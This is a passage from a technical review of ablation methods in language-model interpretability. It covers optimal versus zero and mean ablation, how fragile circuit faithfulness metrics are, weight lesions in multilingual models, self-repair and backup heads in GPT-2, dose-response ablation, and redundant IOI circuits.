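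Zeroing units with very large activations can cause similar trouble through normalisation. Before a component reads the residual stream, the model divides the stream by its overall size, usually the root mean square of its numbers. Suppose one number in the stream is 1,000 and the other 999 numbers have a size of about 1. The root mean square is then about 32, so the component reads the ordinary numbers as about 0.03. Setting the large number to zero reduces the root mean square to about 1, and the component then reads every other number as about 32 times larger than before. Hanna and colleagues objected to the language-network result on the grounds that zeroing such units could ruin a model whatever the units do.

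Sinks and very large activations often occur together at the opening marker, which makes them easier to test for. The marker has no earlier tokens to attend to, so each unit's activation there is the same in every prompt. Replacing that activation with its average at that position changes nothing, whereas zero ablation removes it. If broad damage disappears when the experimenter uses a separate average for each position instead of zeros, a disrupted sink is one possible cause, but if the damage remains, something else caused it.

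### Optimal ablation

Li and Janson designed optimal ablation to separate the harm of losing a component from the harm of replacing it badly. They start from a question: how well could the model have done the task without this component? To answer it, they replace the component's activation with the constant

a\* = the value of a that minimises E[ L( M_A(X, a), M(X) ) ].

Here X is a random input from the task, M(X) is the intact model's prediction, and M_A(X, a) is the prediction when component A outputs a for every input. L measures how far apart the two predictions are, and E is the average over inputs. No formula gives a\* directly, so Li and Janson start from the component's average activation and adjust it in small steps that reduce the loss.

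"Optimal Ablation for Interpretability" distinguishes two ways that ablation can do harm. Deletion removes information about the input that later layers would have used. "Spoofing" inserts misleading information, which may make the model treat the input as a different one or put the model into a state that no training input produced. Zero, mean, resample and optimal ablation all use replacements that don't depend on the input, so they all delete everything the component conveyed about it. Any difference in harm between them must therefore come from spoofing.

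Optimal ablation does the least harm of the four methods. To see why, let g(a) be the expected loss when the replacement is a. Zero and mean ablation each use a single value of a. Resample ablation uses many, so its expected loss is an average of g(a) over those values. Optimal ablation uses a\*, the value that minimises g(a), and neither a single value of g(a) nor an average of several can be lower than g(a\*).

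Li and Janson measured the difference on indirect object identification (IOI) in GPT-2 small, ablating one attention head or MLP block at a time. They also tested counterfactual ablation, which replaces the component's activation with its activation on the same sentence with different names.

| Method | Loss from optimal ablation as a share of loss from this method (median component) | Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation |
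|---|---|---|
| Zero | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Resample | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Mean | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Counterfactual | 88.9% | – |
| Optimal | – | 0.907 |

For the median component, zero ablation did nine times as much harm as optimal ablation, and mean ablation did three times as much. By Li and Janson's reasoning, spoofing caused at least eight-ninths of the harm from zero ablation and at least two-thirds of the harm from mean ablation. Most of the damage in an ordinary ablation experiment can therefore come from the replacement value. This comparison covered only one task, so the share of harm caused by spoofing may differ on others.

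Spoofing also affects tests of sufficiency. For circuits of 1,000 connections on IOI, the best circuit under optimal ablation had 32% lower loss than the best under counterfactual ablation, 62% lower than under mean ablation and 88% lower than under resample ablation. The choice of method also changed how published circuits compared with alternatives. Under optimal ablation, the best circuit of the same size as the published IOI circuit had only 29% lower loss than the published one. Under the other methods, an automatic search found smaller circuits with 84% to 85% lower loss. Li and Janson conclude that the other methods made the published circuit look worse than it is.

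Optimal ablation has limits, some of which Li and Janson acknowledge. If a component normally sends strong and exact information, any constant that replaces its output may still pass on some wrong information. The search may also find a constant that activates mechanisms the intact model does not use for the task. They think this is unlikely for complex tasks, because a model would waste capacity by keeping many dormant mechanisms. But GPT-2 small has backup name mover heads for the very task they studied, which makes this argument less reassuring.

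The constant also preserves whatever the task's inputs have in common. If every answer is a name and a component signals that a name comes next, the best constant for that component will probably preserve the signal. Damage under optimal ablation is therefore evidence that the component carries information that varies within the task, but a lack of damage doesn't show that the component is unnecessary for the task.

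### How far faithfulness scores depend on the method

Earlier in 2024, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) had shown in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* how much the details of an ablation can change a circuit's score. They listed six choices that an experimenter has to make:

| Choice | Options |
|---|---|
| Size of unit | Heads, MLP blocks, neurons or features |
| What to ablate | A unit's whole output, one connection, or one complete path from input to output |
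| Replacement value | Zero, an average, a value from another input, or noise |
| Positions | Every token, or only certain tokens |
| Direction | Damage a clean run, or restore a corrupted one |
| Target | The circuit, or everything outside it |

Miller and colleagues reviewed seven earlier studies, each of which had used a different combination of ablation choices. They then retested published circuits, including those for indirect object identification (IOI) and the docstring task.

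Wang and colleagues defined the IOI circuit by its connections but tested it by ablating whole heads, which left many connections outside the circuit intact. The circuit scored 87% on this test. When Miller and colleagues instead ablated the connections outside the circuit, the score rose to nearly 150%, so the isolated circuit favoured the right name by more than the full model did. Scores varied widely between prompts, and some exceeded 10,000%.

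With so much variation, the result depends on the averaging method. Suppose the full model's logit difference is 1 on one prompt and 5 on another, and the circuit's is 3 on both. The full model and the circuit both average 3, so the ratio of the averages is 100%. But the circuit's ratio to the full model is 300% on the first prompt and 60% on the second, so the average of the ratios is 180%. Wang and colleagues had used the ratio of the averages.

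The IOI score also rose with the number of prompts used to calculate the replacement averages, and averaging over only about four prompts reproduced the original 87%. Miller and colleagues suspect that averages over so few prompts still favour particular names and push the model towards wrong answers, which would be spoofing in Li and Janson's terms.

In the original test, the docstring circuit had an accuracy of 58%, compared with 56% for the full model. That test replaced the output of whole heads at every token, although the circuit specifies both connections and positions. The score fell sharply when Miller and colleagues ablated connections instead of whole heads and took the specified positions into account. It rose sharply again when they replaced activations with averages instead of values from other prompts.

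Miller and colleagues conclude that the ablation partly defines the task. Zero ablation tests whether a circuit can produce the whole behaviour, including outputting a name at all. Ablating with averages over similar sentences already supplies the information that a name comes next, so the circuit only has to select which name. A search method can also seem inaccurate when it uses a different ablation from the one that defined the correct circuit. Conmy and colleagues had defined the correct circuits in two compiled models by zero ablation but searched for them with resample ablation. When Miller and colleagues used the same kind of ablation for both, all three search methods found the circuits perfectly.

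Later work supports their warning for tests of sufficiency, but removing a circuit seems to give steadier results. In *Beyond Transfer Accuracy*, Nur'aini, Purwarianti and colleagues (2026) looked for heads that two Llama 3.2 models use to judge the sentiment of text in Indonesian and related languages. In the smaller model, mean-ablating about 63 of the 512 heads reduced accuracy on Indonesian by 53%, compared with 14% or less for three control sets of the same size. When they repeated the tests with zero ablation, the accuracy of the circuit by itself became more variable, but removing the circuit still did more harm on average than removing any of the control sets.

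Miller and colleagues saw a similar contrast in a circuit that Pythia 2.8B uses to recall which of three sports an athlete plays. The isolated circuit's accuracy fell to zero when the replacement values came from other prompts instead of being averages, whereas removing the circuit destroyed performance with either method. This is probably because testing whether a circuit is sufficient replaces nearly the whole model, so the effects of poor replacement values accumulate. Removal tests are less exposed to this problem only when the circuit is small, because removing a large one also replaces much of the model.

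### Lesions in multilingual models

*Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment* (Cui, Sun and colleagues, April 2026) shows how hard it can be to interpret severe damage. Cui, Sun and colleagues asked whether the parts of a model that serve several languages also make its activity resemble human brain activity. They used six models with 7 to 14 billion parameters and brain scans of 112 people, who had listened to about 100 minutes of *The Little Prince* in their native English, Chinese or French.

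Their lesions removed weights, which are the learned numbers that connect units, instead of overwriting activations. They trained each model further on novels in each language and scored every weight by

importance = size of the weight × sum over training steps of the size of its gradient,

where the gradient is the rate at which the loss changes with that weight. To find the shared core, they added a weight's scores for the three languages. They then set the top 1% of weights to zero in every layer and type of component.

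Cui and colleagues measured the language model's fit to the brain by training a linear model to predict each small brain region's signal from the language model's final-layer activations, then correlating the predictions with held-out recordings. Removing the shared core reduced this correlation by 60.32% on average. They interpret this as evidence that the language model and the brain rely on similar processing common to all three languages.

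The lesion also nearly destroyed the models' ability to predict text. In Qwen2.5-7B, perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token, rose from 6.75 to about 3.79 million. Assigning equal probability to every token in the model's vocabulary would give a perplexity of only about 152,000. The lesioned model did far worse because it assigned high probability to wrong tokens. A model that had only lost information could still have spread probability across likely words, so this result suggests that the lesion produced misleading activity as well as deleting information.

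Cui and colleagues also removed randomly chosen weights as a control, to separate the effect of losing the core from the effect of losing weights in general. They also point out that the fit fell most in brain regions that specialise in language. They think these two results make it less plausible that general damage explains the whole fall, but "do not fully resolve" the question, because the fall may partly reflect a general corruption of the model's activity.

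Their doubt is justified. The importance score favours large weights, so unless the random weights were equally large, zeroing the core changed the model more than the control did. The location of the losses is also weak evidence, because the intact models predicted activity best in the language regions, and prediction accuracy there therefore had the most room to fall in any kind of collapse.

The study's other lesions, which targeted single languages, are more informative. For each language, Cui and colleagues found the weights that ranked much higher in importance for that language than for the other two, and removed the top 1%. These lesions left the models' general abilities mostly intact. In one of the Mistral models, each lesion reduced the fit most for native speakers of the matching language. General corruption does not easily explain why equally large lesions affect different groups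 of listeners. But the effects were smaller than those of removing the core, and the English and French lesions both affected English and French listeners more than Chinese listeners.

To find out what the core contributes, Cui and colleagues propose removing different percentages of the weights and comparing the removal of the core with other lesions that harm language modelling equally. Both tests would help explain broad damage of any kind.

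### Tests that can separate the explanations

An experimenter who finds broad damage can change the replacement value, vary the size of the lesion, compare lesions that cause the same general loss, and ablate smaller units.

| Test | Pattern | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Several replacement values | Broad damage with zeros, but little with averages or optimal constants | The zeros removed a constant signal or disrupted later layers |
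| | Broad damage with every value, including constants fitted to each task | The tasks all use varying information from these units |
| Graded lesion sizes | Small lesions harm one task, large ones harm all | General damage from large lesions hides a selective effect |
| | All tasks decline together from the smallest lesion | The tasks share the units |
| | Nothing happens up to a certain size, then every task fails | The whole model breaks down, or the lesion exhausts its redundancy |
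| Lesions matched for general loss | The tasks suffer more than after the comparison lesion | The units matter to these tasks beyond their effect on text in general |
| | The tasks suffer equally | The harm follows general degradation, whatever caused it |
| Smaller units | Different parts of the unit affect different tasks | The unit contains separate mechanisms |
| | The same small parts affect every task | The tasks share machinery at this scale too |

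Li and Subramani's component circuits have passed part of the first test. They repeated their experiments using averages for each token position instead of zeros. They calculated these averages from altered versions of the questions on which they measured accuracy. The averages preserve any constant signal, including activity at an opening marker that never changes. The accuracy losses for each pair of tasks followed nearly the same pattern as with zeros (correlation 0.97), and the damage was still broad. The broad damage therefore does not result only from zeroing constant signals or attention sinks.

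With neuron circuits, zero ablation seems to have caused some of the broad damage. The average specificity gap for EAP-IG circuits rose from 29.4 points with zero ablation to 36.1 with mean ablation. In Llama 3.2 3B it rose from 19.9 to 32.2, although necessity fell from 0.51 to 0.46. Most likely, mean ablation did less damage both to the circuit's own task and to other tasks, and the damage to other tasks fell more.

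However, averages can also give later layers misleading inputs, especially when they replace dozens of components at once. Li and Subramani did not try optimal ablation. Anyone who does should fit the constants separately for each task they test, because a constant fitted to addition might itself disrupt IOI. It would also help to compare averages over one task with averages over ordinary text. If only the ordinary-text averages cause damage, the units probably carry information that is constant within the task, such as that the answer must be a letter.

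A graded series can vary either the number of units or the strength of the ablation. For the latter, the experimenter replaces the normal activation with

α × normal activation + (1 − α) × replacement,

and lowers α from 1 to 0. Li and Janson use this mixture in their search for circuits. Li and Subramani varied the number of units, and their Addition circuit lost its specificity as it grew, which fits the pattern in which large lesions hide a selective effect. But the larger circuits also brought in different components, so size was not the only thing that changed. Removing random subsets of a single circuit would keep the kind of unit the same on average. To rule out a difference in fragility, the experimenter would also need a second lesion that harms a different task first.

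To match lesions for general loss, the experimenter also needs a graded series for the comparison set. Suppose that removing 0.05% of a model's weights, all from the core, raises its loss on ordinary text from 1.9 to 2.4 and lowers its fit to the brain by 30%. The experimenter then removes random weights until the loss also reaches 2.4, which might take 3% of them. If the fit falls by only 10%, the core matters to the fit beyond its effect on language modelling. If the fit falls by 30%, it may depend only on how well the model predicts text. The lesions have to be mild, because two models that can no longer predict text at all will probably do equally badly on any other measure.

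Equal damage in a matched comparison may reflect the model's dependence on the ablated units rather than an artefact of the ablation. If a set of units processes all text, removing it will raise the general loss because the model depends on it, and matching for that loss hides the effect. Experimenters can distinguish the two explanations by repeating the ablation with optimal constants. If the increase in general loss mostly disappears, it came from the replacement values or the missing constant signal. An increase that persists is better evidence that different tasks share the ablated units.

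Ablating smaller units can reveal separate mechanisms even when broad damage persists whichever replacement value is used. The contrast between Li and Subramani's component and neuron circuits held whether activations were replaced with zeros or averages, so much of the broad damage probably comes from ablating whole MLP blocks that contain different neurons for different tasks. Tasks share these blocks because of how the model is organised, but that doesn't mean the model does the tasks in the same way.

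## Does ablation recruit backups or reveal effects already present?

An ablation changes the activations that later components receive but not their weights, so the weights already determine how a backup will respond to damage. The disagreement is about what that response is. On one account, a backup is dormant in the intact model and becomes active when the primary set fails. On the other, later components always respond to the primary set, often by opposing it, and an ablation only removes the input they were responding to.

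Comparing only the intact model with the fully ablated one may not show whether ablation recruited a backup or revealed an effect already present. Suppose a head adds 1.0 to the logit of the right answer, but removing it lowers that logit by only 0.3. This could happen because a dormant backup adds 0.7 once the head's output has fallen by more than half, or because a later unit always subtracts 70% of whatever the head adds.

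| Head's output | Logit with a dormant backup | Logit with an opposing unit |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 1.0 + 0 = 1.0 | 1.0 − 0.7 = 0.3 |
| Half | 0.5 + 0 = 0.5 | 0.5 − 0.35 = 0.15 |
| None | 0 + 0.7 = 0.7 | 0 − 0 = 0 |

Removing the full output reduces performance by 0.3 in both models. Removing half of it reduces performance by 0.5 in the first model and 0.15 in the second, so a partial ablation can distinguish between the two accounts.

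### Self-repair in single heads

The early studies of self-repair used IOI sentences or removed whole layers. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, instead resample-ablated single heads while several models read ordinary text. For Pythia-1B, they used a million tokens from the data that had trained it. At each token they calculated

self-repair = change in the right token's logit − change in the head's direct effect.

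For example, if a head contributes 0.5 directly and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

Many heads in later layers showed self-repair on average, but it was incomplete, so ablating them still lowered the logit. Self-repair also varied greatly from token to token. Ablating the same head might trigger almost no repair on one token and so much on another that the prediction improved. For some heads with large direct effects, the size of that effect hardly predicted the loss. Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair was unlikely to have a single explanation or follow simple rules.

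They did find two mechanisms that contribute to it. The first is LayerNorm, the step that divides the residual stream by a measure of its size before the model calculates its logits. Removing a head usually makes the stream smaller, so the division leaves everything else in it slightly larger. If S and S′ are the divisors before and after the ablation, and no other component responds, then

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect.

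Suppose the original logit is 10, the head's direct effect is 0.5, and S/S′ is 1.02. The first term adds 0.20 and the second subtracts 0.51, so the logit falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5, even though no other component compensates for the ablated head.

Rushing and Nanda estimate that LayerNorm makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect, but treat this figure as a rough guide. They calculated the share for each token and limited it to between 0% and 100% before averaging, because some raw shares were extreme. An average of 30% could therefore also mean that LayerNorm repairs more than the whole direct effect on about 30% of tokens and little on the others.

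In the second mechanism, ablation weakens the erasure that McGrath and colleagues had seen in whole MLP blocks. Rushing and Nanda traced much of this effect to a few neurons at a time. The final MLP block of Llama-7B has 11,008 neurons, yet the neuron that compensated most for one head made up for at least 10% of the head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. The neurons differed between prompts. In Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten strongest on more than 16% of the tokens they examined.

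Neither mechanism involves a dormant backup, but Rushing and Nanda also describe a process that would produce one, which they call iterative inference. Early in the model, some component writes a signal that a name needs copying. The first head able to copy the name does so and writes a second signal that the task is done. Ablating that head leaves the first signal without the second, so a later head copies the name.

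They have some evidence for this. When they gave the backup name movers in GPT-2 small the residual stream that the name movers normally read, the backups started copying names. However, this is equivalent to zeroing every component between the two groups, itself a severe ablation. They also found a head in GPT-2 Medium that contributes less when its own output is added to its input, as it might if that output signalled that the task was done. But they had the impression that previous token and induction heads are not repaired, so iterative inference would not apply to every kind of head.

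### The interaction between a head and the rest of the model

Vaidvanathan and colleagues need four runs to separate a head's effect from how that effect depends on the rest of the model. Let Y(rest, head) be the logit difference when the rest of the model receives one sentence and the head's value comes from the same sentence or a different one.

| Run | Rest of the model | Head |
|---|---|---|
| Y(clean, clean) | Clean sentence | Clean value |
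| Y(clean, corrupted) | Clean sentence | Corrupted value |
| Y(corrupted, clean) | Corrupted sentence | Clean value |
| Y(corrupted, corrupted) | Corrupted sentence | Corrupted value |

In these terms, noising and denoising measure

noising effect = Y(clean, clean) − Y(clean, corrupted)

denoising effect = Y(corrupted, clean) − Y(corrupted, corrupted).

Now start from the fully corrupted run. Restoring the head alone adds the denoising effect. Restoring everything else alone adds Y(clean, corrupted) − Y(corrupted, corrupted). If the two contributions were independent, restoring both would add their sum. The interaction is whatever is left over:

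interaction = Y(clean, clean) − Y(corrupted, clean) − Y(clean, corrupted) + Y(corrupted, corrupted).

Adding this to the denoising effect cancels both runs in that effect and leaves Y(clean, clean) − Y(clean, corrupted), which is the noising effect. So

noising effect = denoising effect + interaction.

Denoising compares two runs in which the rest of the model is corrupted, so its effect leaves out the interaction. Vaidvanathan and colleagues therefore call it the pure effect. This name assumes that the corrupted run is the baseline. If the clean run were the baseline, noising would give the pure effect and denoising would include the interaction. In both cases, a head's measured effect depends on the state of the rest of the model.

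The difference can be large, as it is for L9H9 (head 9 of layer 9, counting from zero), one of the three name movers. The corrupted sentence has the same template as the clean one but three new names, none of them repeated. Restoring L9H9 in the corrupted run raises the logit difference by 2.575, more than restoring any other head does. Corrupting it in the clean run lowers the logit difference by only 0.294, which ranks 12th among the heads. The interaction is 0.294 − 2.575 = −2.281. Restoring L9H6, another name mover, raises the logit difference by 1.085, but its interaction is −1.558, so corrupting it in the clean run raises the logit difference by 0.473.

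The pattern is reversed for heads that process repeated names. Restoring the induction head L5H5 in a corrupted run raises the metric by only 0.020, because the corrupted sentence repeats no name and the later heads do not use L5H5's signal. Corrupting L5H5 in a clean run lowers the metric by 1.082. Ranking heads by denoising would place L9H9 first and miss most of the duplicate token, induction and previous token heads. Ranking by noising would find those heads but understate the importance of the name movers.

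A large negative interaction shows that the rest of the model reduces the effect of ablating a head. It doesn't show whether this happens because backup heads raise the correct name's score or because negative name movers lower it less.

The choice of corrupted sentence also changes the interaction. Vaidvanathan and colleagues prove that the interaction depends on how much the corruption changes the head's output, how much it changes everything that bypasses the head, and how nonlinearly the later layers respond to the two changes together. If the later layers add the two effects, the interaction is zero. When the corrupted sentence swapped the two names, noising and denoising ranked the heads of GPT-2 small almost identically, with a correlation of 0.92. With three new names, the correlation fell to 0.51, and to 0.15 in GPT-2 Medium.

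Compiled models are poorly suited to studying this question. In 99 of 129 programs compiled with Tracr, every interaction was essentially zero, because a compiled model stores each variable separately and each operation reads only the variables it needs. Good performance on these models therefore doesn't show that a method can handle the interactions that make backups hard to find.

### Interactions between groups of heads

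The same reasoning applies when an experimenter ablates several heads at once. The joint loss is the sum of the separate losses plus the interactions among every pair and larger set. Redundancy makes the interaction between two ablated groups positive, because the calculation starts from a clean run and counts losses. The interaction between a head and the rest of the model is instead negative under redundancy, because that calculation starts from a corrupted run and counts gains. For an OR gate worth 3 logits, the interaction is +3 when counting losses and −3 when counting gains.

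Ablating all 144 heads of GPT-2 small damages IOI performance less than ablating only the 26 circuit heads, because the interaction between the circuit and the other 118 heads is negative. Ablating the circuit alone causes a loss of 4.75, ablating the other heads alone causes a loss of 1.44, and the interaction is −2.52. These sum to 3.67, which matches the measured 3.68 apart from rounding. The full ablation did less damage than the circuit ablation on 860 of 1,000 sentence pairs. The outside heads help the intact model but do harm once the circuit is ablated, so a researcher who examined them only after the ablation would misjudge their normal role.

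For the eight documented backups, Vaidvanathan and colleagues measured the noising effect twice, with the name movers intact and with all three ablated.

| Backup | Behaviour in the original study | Effect in the intact model | Change once the name movers are ablated |
|---|---|---|---|
| L10H10 | Like a name mover | 0.113 | −0.015 |
| L10H1 | Like a name mover | 0.110 | +0.017 |
| L9H0 | Like a name mover | −0.024 | +0.009 |
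| L10H6 | Like a name mover | 0.177 | +0.097 |
| L10H2 | Copies both names | 0.052 | +0.260 |
| L11H9 | Copies both names | 0.045 | +0.066 |
| L9H7 | Attends to the repeated name and lowers its score | 0.336 | +0.028 |
| L11H2 | Favours the wrong name | −0.359 | +0.596 |

Three of the four heads that most resemble name movers hardly changed. The effect of L10H2, which copies both names, rose from 0.05 to 0.31. L11H2 changed most, from harming performance by 0.36 to helping it by 0.24.

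Ablating the name movers could not have changed what L9H0 writes, because L9H0 is in the same layer as two of them and one layer before the third, so it never receives their output. The ablation can alter only how later components use what L9H0 writes. L9H0 is still among the eight backup heads because Wang and colleagues picked them by the size of their direct effect after the ablation, without requiring that the effect had grown. This may also be why conditional co-ablation, which ranks heads by growth, placed only four of the eight among its top eight.

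The two measurements differ, however. Wang and colleagues measured direct effects and replaced activations with averages. Vaidvanathan and colleagues replaced activations with values from other sentences and let later heads respond, so those heads could have cancelled a rise in L10H10's direct effect.

The head whose effect changed most was L10H7, a negative name mover outside the backup group. It lowered the logit difference by 1.25 in the intact model and raised it by 0.27 after the name movers were ablated. That change of about 1.5 is larger than the combined change of all eight backups, about 1.06.

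L10H7 also shows why a positive interaction is not enough to identify a backup. Its interaction with the S-inhibition head L8H6 is +0.63, because L10H7 does only half as much harm when L8H6 is ablated. L8H6 helps the model find the right name and L10H7 works against that name, so neither is a backup for the other. Yet their interaction has the same sign as that of a primary head and its backup.

Interactions of this kind occur in the greater-than task as well as in IOI. In GPT-2 small, ablating the second MLP block lowers performance on the task by 0.374, and ablating the third lowers it by 0.517. Ablating both lowers it by 1.107, which is 0.216 more than the sum of the separate effects. The earlier study of that circuit did not ablate combinations of blocks to look for this interaction.

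### Ablation as a dose

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that the compensating response is a fixed relation, already active in the intact model. They tested this by varying the strength of the damage instead of comparing two states. They asked four instruction-tuned models with 7 to 9 billion parameters to judge statements as true or false. Each true statement had a false partner that differed only in the fact it asserted. They measured the margin, which is the average logit of words for the right verdict minus that of words for the wrong one.

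In each model, one or two MLP neurons did much of the work. Giving these core neurons their values from the partner statement removed 53% to 57% of the margin. The dose, written λ, describes where an intervention sets such a neuron. If its activation is a on the statement being judged and a′ on the partner, then

activation at dose λ = (a + a′)/2 + λ × (a − a′)/2.

Suppose a core neuron has an activation of 6 on a true statement and 2 on its false partner. For the true statement, a dose of 1 keeps the activation at its normal value of 6, a dose of 0 sets it to the midpoint of 4, which favours neither verdict, and a dose of −1 sets it to the partner's value of 2.

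| Value given to the neuron | Dose on the true statement | Dose on the false statement |
|---|---|---|
| Its normal value | 1 | 1 |
| The midpoint, 4 | 0 | 0 |
| The partner's value | −1 | −1 |
| Zero | −2 | 2 |

Zeroing this neuron pushes its signal beyond the value for "false" on the true statement and doubles the evidence for the right answer on the false statement, so it does not remove the signal. Mean ablation gives a dose near 0 on average if the averaged set is balanced, but the dose varies between pairs. In resample ablation, the dose depends on the other input. With any of these methods, the experimenter tests a mixture of doses without having chosen them.

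Ahmad and colleagues then measured how 81 smaller units in later layers, mostly MLP neurons, responded. They had selected candidates from the weights alone, looking for units that promote or suppress words such as "true", "wrong" and "fake". At each dose they gave one unit its value from the partner statement and recorded how far the margin fell. They took that value from a run in which the core neurons were at the mirror-image dose. A positive contribution E means that the unit supports the right verdict, and a negative one means that it opposes it. For doses between −1 and 1 they propose the law

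E = own + γ × λ.

Here "own" is the unit's contribution at dose 0, averaged over true and false statements, and γ is the change in its contribution per unit of dose. A unit with a negative γ is called a counterweight, because it opposes the verdict more when the core signal is stronger, and a unit with a positive γ is called a relay.

One of Mistral's counterweights has an own value of −0.39 and a γ of −0.40. Under the law, its contribution should be −0.79 in the intact model, −0.39 at dose 0 and about zero at dose −1. The measured contributions were about −0.76 in the intact model and 0.04 at dose −1.

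Of the 81 units, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero. Of these, 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. Ahmad and colleagues fitted the lines to responses at doses of 1, 0 and −1, then tested them at doses of 0.5 and −0.5. The predictions were off by a median of 9% of each unit's range and explained 65% to 91% of the variance, depending on the model. Beyond a dose of −1, the responses levelled off and no longer followed the lines.

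Ahmad and colleagues also tested whether LayerNorm could explain the response. In three featured units, one each from Llama, Gemma and Qwen, it accounted for at most 4.5% of the change in contribution, and in half the cases it would have pushed the other way. This is compatible with the 30% that Rushing and Nanda reported, which is a share of a deleted head's direct effect. Moving a neuron to its value on the partner statement need not shrink the residual stream as deletion does, and Ahmad and colleagues say their result does not carry over to deletion.

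Units whose input weights more closely matched the direction in which the core neurons write also tended to have larger γ, with rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.82. This shows that the units read the core signal directly, but not how they respond to it, because a dormant backup would also have to read the signal to detect its loss. The untuned versions of the four models had the same kinds of response, so instruction tuning did not create them.

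### How much the straight line establishes

The 68 units passed a test of whether their contribution changes with dose, not whether it changes linearly. Predicting the contribution at half doses comes closer to testing linearity, but it is less demanding than it looks. Suppose a unit's contribution is 0 at doses from 1 to 0, then rises steadily to 1 at dose −1. A line fitted to the values at doses 1, 0 and −1 would miss the values at the half doses by only 0.08, or 8% of the range. The error for the typical unit in the study was about as large.

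A comparison in the paper's appendix gives better evidence against such a switch. Over 324 held-out values, the total squared error was 7,501 for straight lines, 1,929 for straight segments joining neighbouring doses, and 1,188 for quadratic curves. With the imagined switch at dose 0, the segments would fit perfectly and the curve would fit worse than the line. The data therefore favour a gentle curve over both a line and a sharp switch, at least for the units that dominate the total. Ahmad and colleagues accept that their test shows that the response is smooth, but not that it is linear.

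Each line was fitted to averages over hundreds of statements, which could still hide units that switch on abruptly. If a unit did so in every statement but at a different dose in each, the average would rise smoothly.

The slope can also vary. In the models with two core neurons, changing both at low doses moved the later units by more than the sum of the effects of changing each alone, so a later unit's response to one core neuron depends on the state of the other.

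These units may not be backups. The featured unit in each model still opposes the right verdict at dose 0, where the core signal is gone. Weaker opposition reduces the damage, but no unit has taken over the core neurons' function. In the Mistral, Gemma and Llama examples, the unit stops opposing the right verdict only as the core neurons begin to push toward the wrong one, and in the Qwen example only after the dose has passed −1. The size of the effect also differs between models. At dose −1, a single neuron in Gemma restores 17% to 25% of the lost margin, while the slope of Llama's strongest counterweight is only −0.03.

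Most of the evidence comes from one true-or-false task, read at one token, with units chosen because their weights relate to truth. The exception is a test on IOI in GPT-2 small, in which Ahmad and colleagues varied the dose of two name movers, L9H6 and L9H9, between two sentences with the names swapped. Seven of the published circuit's ten heads in later layers followed the law, all as counterweights. L10H7 had by far the steepest slope, at −0.89, followed by L11H2 at −0.13 and L10H2 at −0.08. L10H1 and L10H6 did not measurably respond. The other negative name mover, L11H10, had a curved response, which became nearly straight when they controlled L10H7 together with the name movers.

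### Comparing the evidence with the dormant backup

Both sets of IOI results point to L10H7 as the main source of compensation, and this head is highly active in the intact model. L11H2 also has a substantial effect before ablation. For these two heads, ablation mainly changes the strength or direction of an existing effect. L10H1 seems to copy names about as much whether or not the name movers are ablated, so it is neither dormant nor recruited.

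L10H2 is the best candidate for a dormant backup. It contributes 0.05 in the intact model and 0.31 without the name movers. Its negative slope shows that it contributes more as their signal weakens, but a slope fitted across the whole range doesn't show whether the increase begins as soon as the signal starts to weaken. Vaidvanathan and colleagues found that the interaction of L9H9 with the rest of the model grows roughly in proportion to how far they move its output towards the corrupted value. This suggests that the model as a whole compensates gradually, though L10H2 supplies only part of that compensation.

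A dormant backup can also obey the dose law. Gong and colleagues illustrated dormancy with the signal q + (1 − q) × b, where q is the primary set's activation and b is the backup's. The backup's share, (1 − q) × b, is zero in the intact model, where q is 1, and rises linearly as q falls. A linear response therefore rules out a threshold but not a backup that has no effect in the intact model.

To decide between the accounts, an experimenter could weaken all three name movers in small steps, replacing more of their output each time, and measure each backup's contribution at every step. The replacement should be an average over sentences with three unrelated names, so that the final step removes the signal instead of supplying the wrong name. The experimenter should hold LayerNorm's divisor and the two negative name movers at their normal values, so that neither can produce the compensation.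 Plotting a separate curve for each sentence would reveal any switches that averaging would hide.

The informative part of the curve is near the intact model.

| Contribution in the intact model | When the name movers weaken slightly | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| None | No change until much of the signal is gone | A dormant backup that switches on |
| None | A small, immediate rise | A standing relation that balances out in the intact model |
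| Opposes the right name | Less opposition, immediately | A counterweight |
| Supports the right name | No change at any step | A head that works alongside the name movers |

Strengthening the name movers slightly would be a second check. If there is a standing relation, the backup's contribution should fall below its normal level, but if the backup is switched off, its contribution should stay at zero. Ahmad and colleagues tested no doses above 1, so their data cannot show which happens with L10H2.

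## Do several working circuits for one task mean redundancy or an arbitrary choice?

Backup name movers are single heads, but a search can also find several whole circuits in one model that can each do the same task alone. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, found two such circuits for IOI in GPT-2. With every other connection set to zero, each circuit ranked the right name above the wrong one on every test sentence. The circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections and shared only 96. The model may contain two mechanisms for IOI, or the two circuits may be different descriptions of one mechanism.

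### Three models that would each yield two circuits

Suppose a model answers with a margin of 6 logits, and two runs of a search each find a different working circuit. At least three kinds of model could produce this result.

- Two mechanisms: units A1 and A2 form one chain, and units B1 and B2 form another. Either chain produces the full margin of 6, and the two together produce no more than that. Each run finds one chain.
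- One mechanism, described by different subsets: twelve units each add 0.5 to the margin. The search accepts any set that reaches a margin of 2 by itself, so it may return units 1 to 4 in one run and units 5 to 8 in the next.
- An unstable search: a chain of two units produces the whole margin. Every run returns both, plus four idle units that differ from run to run.

Ablation would leave these margins:

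| | Circuit 1 removed | Circuit 2 removed | Both removed | Only the unshared units of both removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two mechanisms | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| One mechanism, different subsets | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Unstable search | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 |

Removing only one circuit distinguishes the first two models by margin but not by accuracy. With two mechanisms, removing either circuit alone causes no loss and removing both causes a loss of 6, so the interaction is large. With one pool of units, removing either circuit alone causes a loss of 2, and these losses add up to the loss of 4 from removing both.

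### Counting every valid explanation

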